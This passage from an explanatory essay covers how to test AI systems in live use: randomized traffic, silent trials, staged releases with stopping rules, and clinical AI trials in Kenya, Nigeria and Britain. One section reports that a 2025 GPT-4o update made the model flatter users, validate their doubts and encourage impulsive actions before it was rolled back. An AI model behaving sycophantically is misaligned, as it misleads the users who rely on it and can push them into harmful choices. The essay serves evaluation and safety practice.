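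Randomizing a small share of traffic fixes that. If a service assigns 2% of requests to one of two models by coin toss, each model has at least a 1% chance of receiving any given request, so the importance weight for a single choice of model cannot exceed 100. The developer can also compare the models on the randomized requests alone. By a standard calculation, the developer needs about 25,000 of these requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in satisfaction from 80% to 81%, and about 780,000 per model for the same chance of detecting that a rare failure has doubled from 3 to 6 per 100,000.

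These numbers assume independent requests. When people learn from a system or return to it, developers need to randomize people instead of requests, which leaves fewer independent units. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized clinicians at 16 Kenyan clinics. 52 clinicians got a language model that checked their notes and warned of possible errors, and 51 worked without it. With so few clinicians, the groups were uneven. At one clinic, 329 of the analyzed patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (0.55 to 1.08).

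A randomized trial also gives evidence only about the outcomes it measures. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) had tested an almost identical tool in the same network. Physicians who rated the patient records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In the later trial, reviewers again preferred the notes written with the tool, but there was no significant reduction in treatment failure. That trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit is still possible. A grader's preference for a new model's responses is evidence of the same kind as the physicians' ratings, so it doesn't tell a developer whether users are better off.

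### Running the new system silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, a new system receives live cases but nobody acts on its output. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* describes such a trial of the AI Clinician in two British hospital groups. Off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations, which were hidden from the doctors on duty.

Silent running is good at exposing differences between old data and current use. *The silent trial* describes a program that predicts obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 0.90 on the original data to 0.50 on new patients. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format. After they made corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

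A new language model can likewise answer live messages while users see only the old model's responses. Unlike replay, this tests the new model on current conversations, with up-to-date information from tools and a realistic load on the software. But as with replay, the new model only continues the old one's conversations, and an agent can't take actions that affect outside systems.

Silent running also can't show how people will respond to the output. In the Kenyan network, Korom and colleagues ran the tool silently for clinicians without access, so they knew which warnings those clinicians would have received. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those who didn't. Staff who watched them found that the tool had become slow under load and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine.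 After the network sped up the software and coached its clinicians, they acted on the warnings more often.

People may also reject good advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin and invented AI advice. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. At these rates, if 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors would let through about 3 unsafe ones and block about 284 safe ones. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, so doctors might miss a larger share of subtle errors.

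Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a design between silent running and a full trial. Health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, and judged both plans without knowing which was which. They had much more information than a grader who reads only the notes, and they protected patients from bad plans. But since the physicians decided the treatment, the design can't show how patients would have fared under either plan.

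The next step planned for the AI Clinician was a bedside study, which Imperial College London registered as *AI Clinician XP2*. Doctors in four intensive care units would see the system's recommendations, in preparation for a large randomized trial. The study excludes patients for whom full treatment is not planned, which should reduce the problem of comfort care. The college last updated the registry entry in February 2023, and the study's status is unknown.

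### Releasing in stages

A staged release exposes a few users to the system first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as going wrong, because bad results are easy to explain away once the release has begun.

Suppose the old model produces some failure in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The first stage of the new model's release covers 50,000 conversations, so the developer expects 10 failures and decides to halt the release if the count reaches 19. If the rate hasn't changed, this rule halts the release by mistake less than 1% of the time. It halts the release about 99% of the time if the rate has tripled, but only about 62% of the time if the rate has doubled. Checking the count against a new limit every day would raise the number of false alarms, so the rule also needs to specify when to check.

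Small first stages can't rule out rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. About 500 of them would have been in the tool group, so even if none had suffered a particular harm, its true rate could have been as high as 6 in 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

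A stopping rule is also useless for a harm that nobody tracks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It reached all users by 25 April 2025, and the company began a full rollback three days later. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the company trained the model partly on user reactions and then relied partly on similar reactions when deciding to release it.

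### Fixing forecasts in advance

A developer can also publish a forecast before release, along with the grader and scoring rule, and score it afterwards. This prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering measure later, and over several releases it shows how far to trust the method. Judging the method takes many forecasts, because someone who guesses whether each of 10 rates will rise or fall has about a 5% chance of getting at least 8 right. Forecasts for one release aren't independent if a single change to the model affects several rates. The score also comes too late to protect the first users.

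### How much evidence does each decision need?

The same log can be strong evidence for one decision and weak evidence for another.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Investigate a possible problem | One case that a person has checked |
| Choose which candidates to test further | The same cases and method for every candidate, with known bad policies ranked last |
| Plan for a common failure rate | A representative sample, a grader checked against people, and a replay that reproduces the current model's real rate |
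| Call a system safe for a particular use | All of this, plus stress tests for severe harms, a staged release with continued monitoring, and an upper limit on the rate of each important harm |

The support a claim needs depends on what it says. One bad recommendation is enough to justify an investigation, even if nobody knows how common such recommendations are. A ranking can still be correct if the same error affects every candidate's score equally, but an estimated rate with that error will be wrong. Safety is the hardest claim to support because it also depends on failures that the logs may not contain.

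The AI Clinician's score could justify further study, but its developers used it to claim that the program's choices were reliably better than doctors' on average. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, advises treating most such results as hypotheses rather than prescriptions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* makes a randomized trial the fifth of six stages, after tests on old records, silent testing and early studies with clinicians. On this view, even a policy that passed every step of Rhee's checklist for stroke studies would be ready for a trial but not for routine patient care.

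Most chatbot updates don't need this much support. A good replay and a brief staged release may be enough for a formatting change, which is easy to reverse, but an agent that can move money needs much more.

### Does waiting for a trial cost lives?

If a new policy works, some patients it could have saved may die while researchers test it. Gottesman and colleagues, who criticized such policies, also wrote that it is unethical to ignore data that could improve patients' health. Hospitals have adopted some tools without a randomized trial, and those tools seem to have helped. Scientific American reports that hospitals used TREWS, a sepsis warning system, in more than 760,000 patient encounters, with results that suggest earlier diagnosis and lower mortality.

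Whether to wait for a trial before adopting a policy depends mainly on how likely the policy is to do harm. Suppose a hospital network treats 10,000 septic patients a year. Experts think a new policy has a 30% chance of saving 500 lives a year, a 20% chance of causing 500 extra deaths a year, and a 50% chance of making no difference. Adopting it at once would save 50 lives a year on average, or 250 over five years. Running a trial in the first year, with 1,500 patients in each group, and adopting the policy only if it works would save about 600 over the same five years, assuming the trial gives the right answer. If the experts saw no chance of harm and the same chance of benefit, adopting it at once would save 750 and running the trial first would save about 620.

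The objection is strong when harm is very unlikely, but a score from records can't establish that it is. Adopting a policy everywhere also removes the comparison group, so the network might never learn that the policy was causing deaths.

Delay is a smaller problem for most AI models. A service with a billion conversations a day could randomize 1% of its traffic and collect 50,000 conversations within minutes. Slow effects such as emotional reliance would still take weeks to appear, but the developer could give most users the new model in the meantime while keeping a randomized group on the old one.

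### Can the trial itself do harm?

A live trial puts people at risk, sometimes from a system that looked safe on old data. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for kidney injury that performed well on past records but worsened outcomes in use. That risk is a good reason to start by running the system silently and then with small groups, but not to skip the trial. The randomized trial of that alert exposed some patients to possible harm, but its comparison group let researchers notice it. A general rollout would have exposed many more people, with no comparison group to reveal the harm.

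Consent matters too. The patients in the Kenyan trial agreed in writing to take part, and after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it planned to let some users opt in to testing before a launch.

These precautions work for limited, reversible harms, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic. If a model might give one user workable instructions for a biological weapon, for example, releasing it to 1% of users would still expose everyone to the danger. Developers have to test such a model in isolation and withhold it if they can't rule out the danger.
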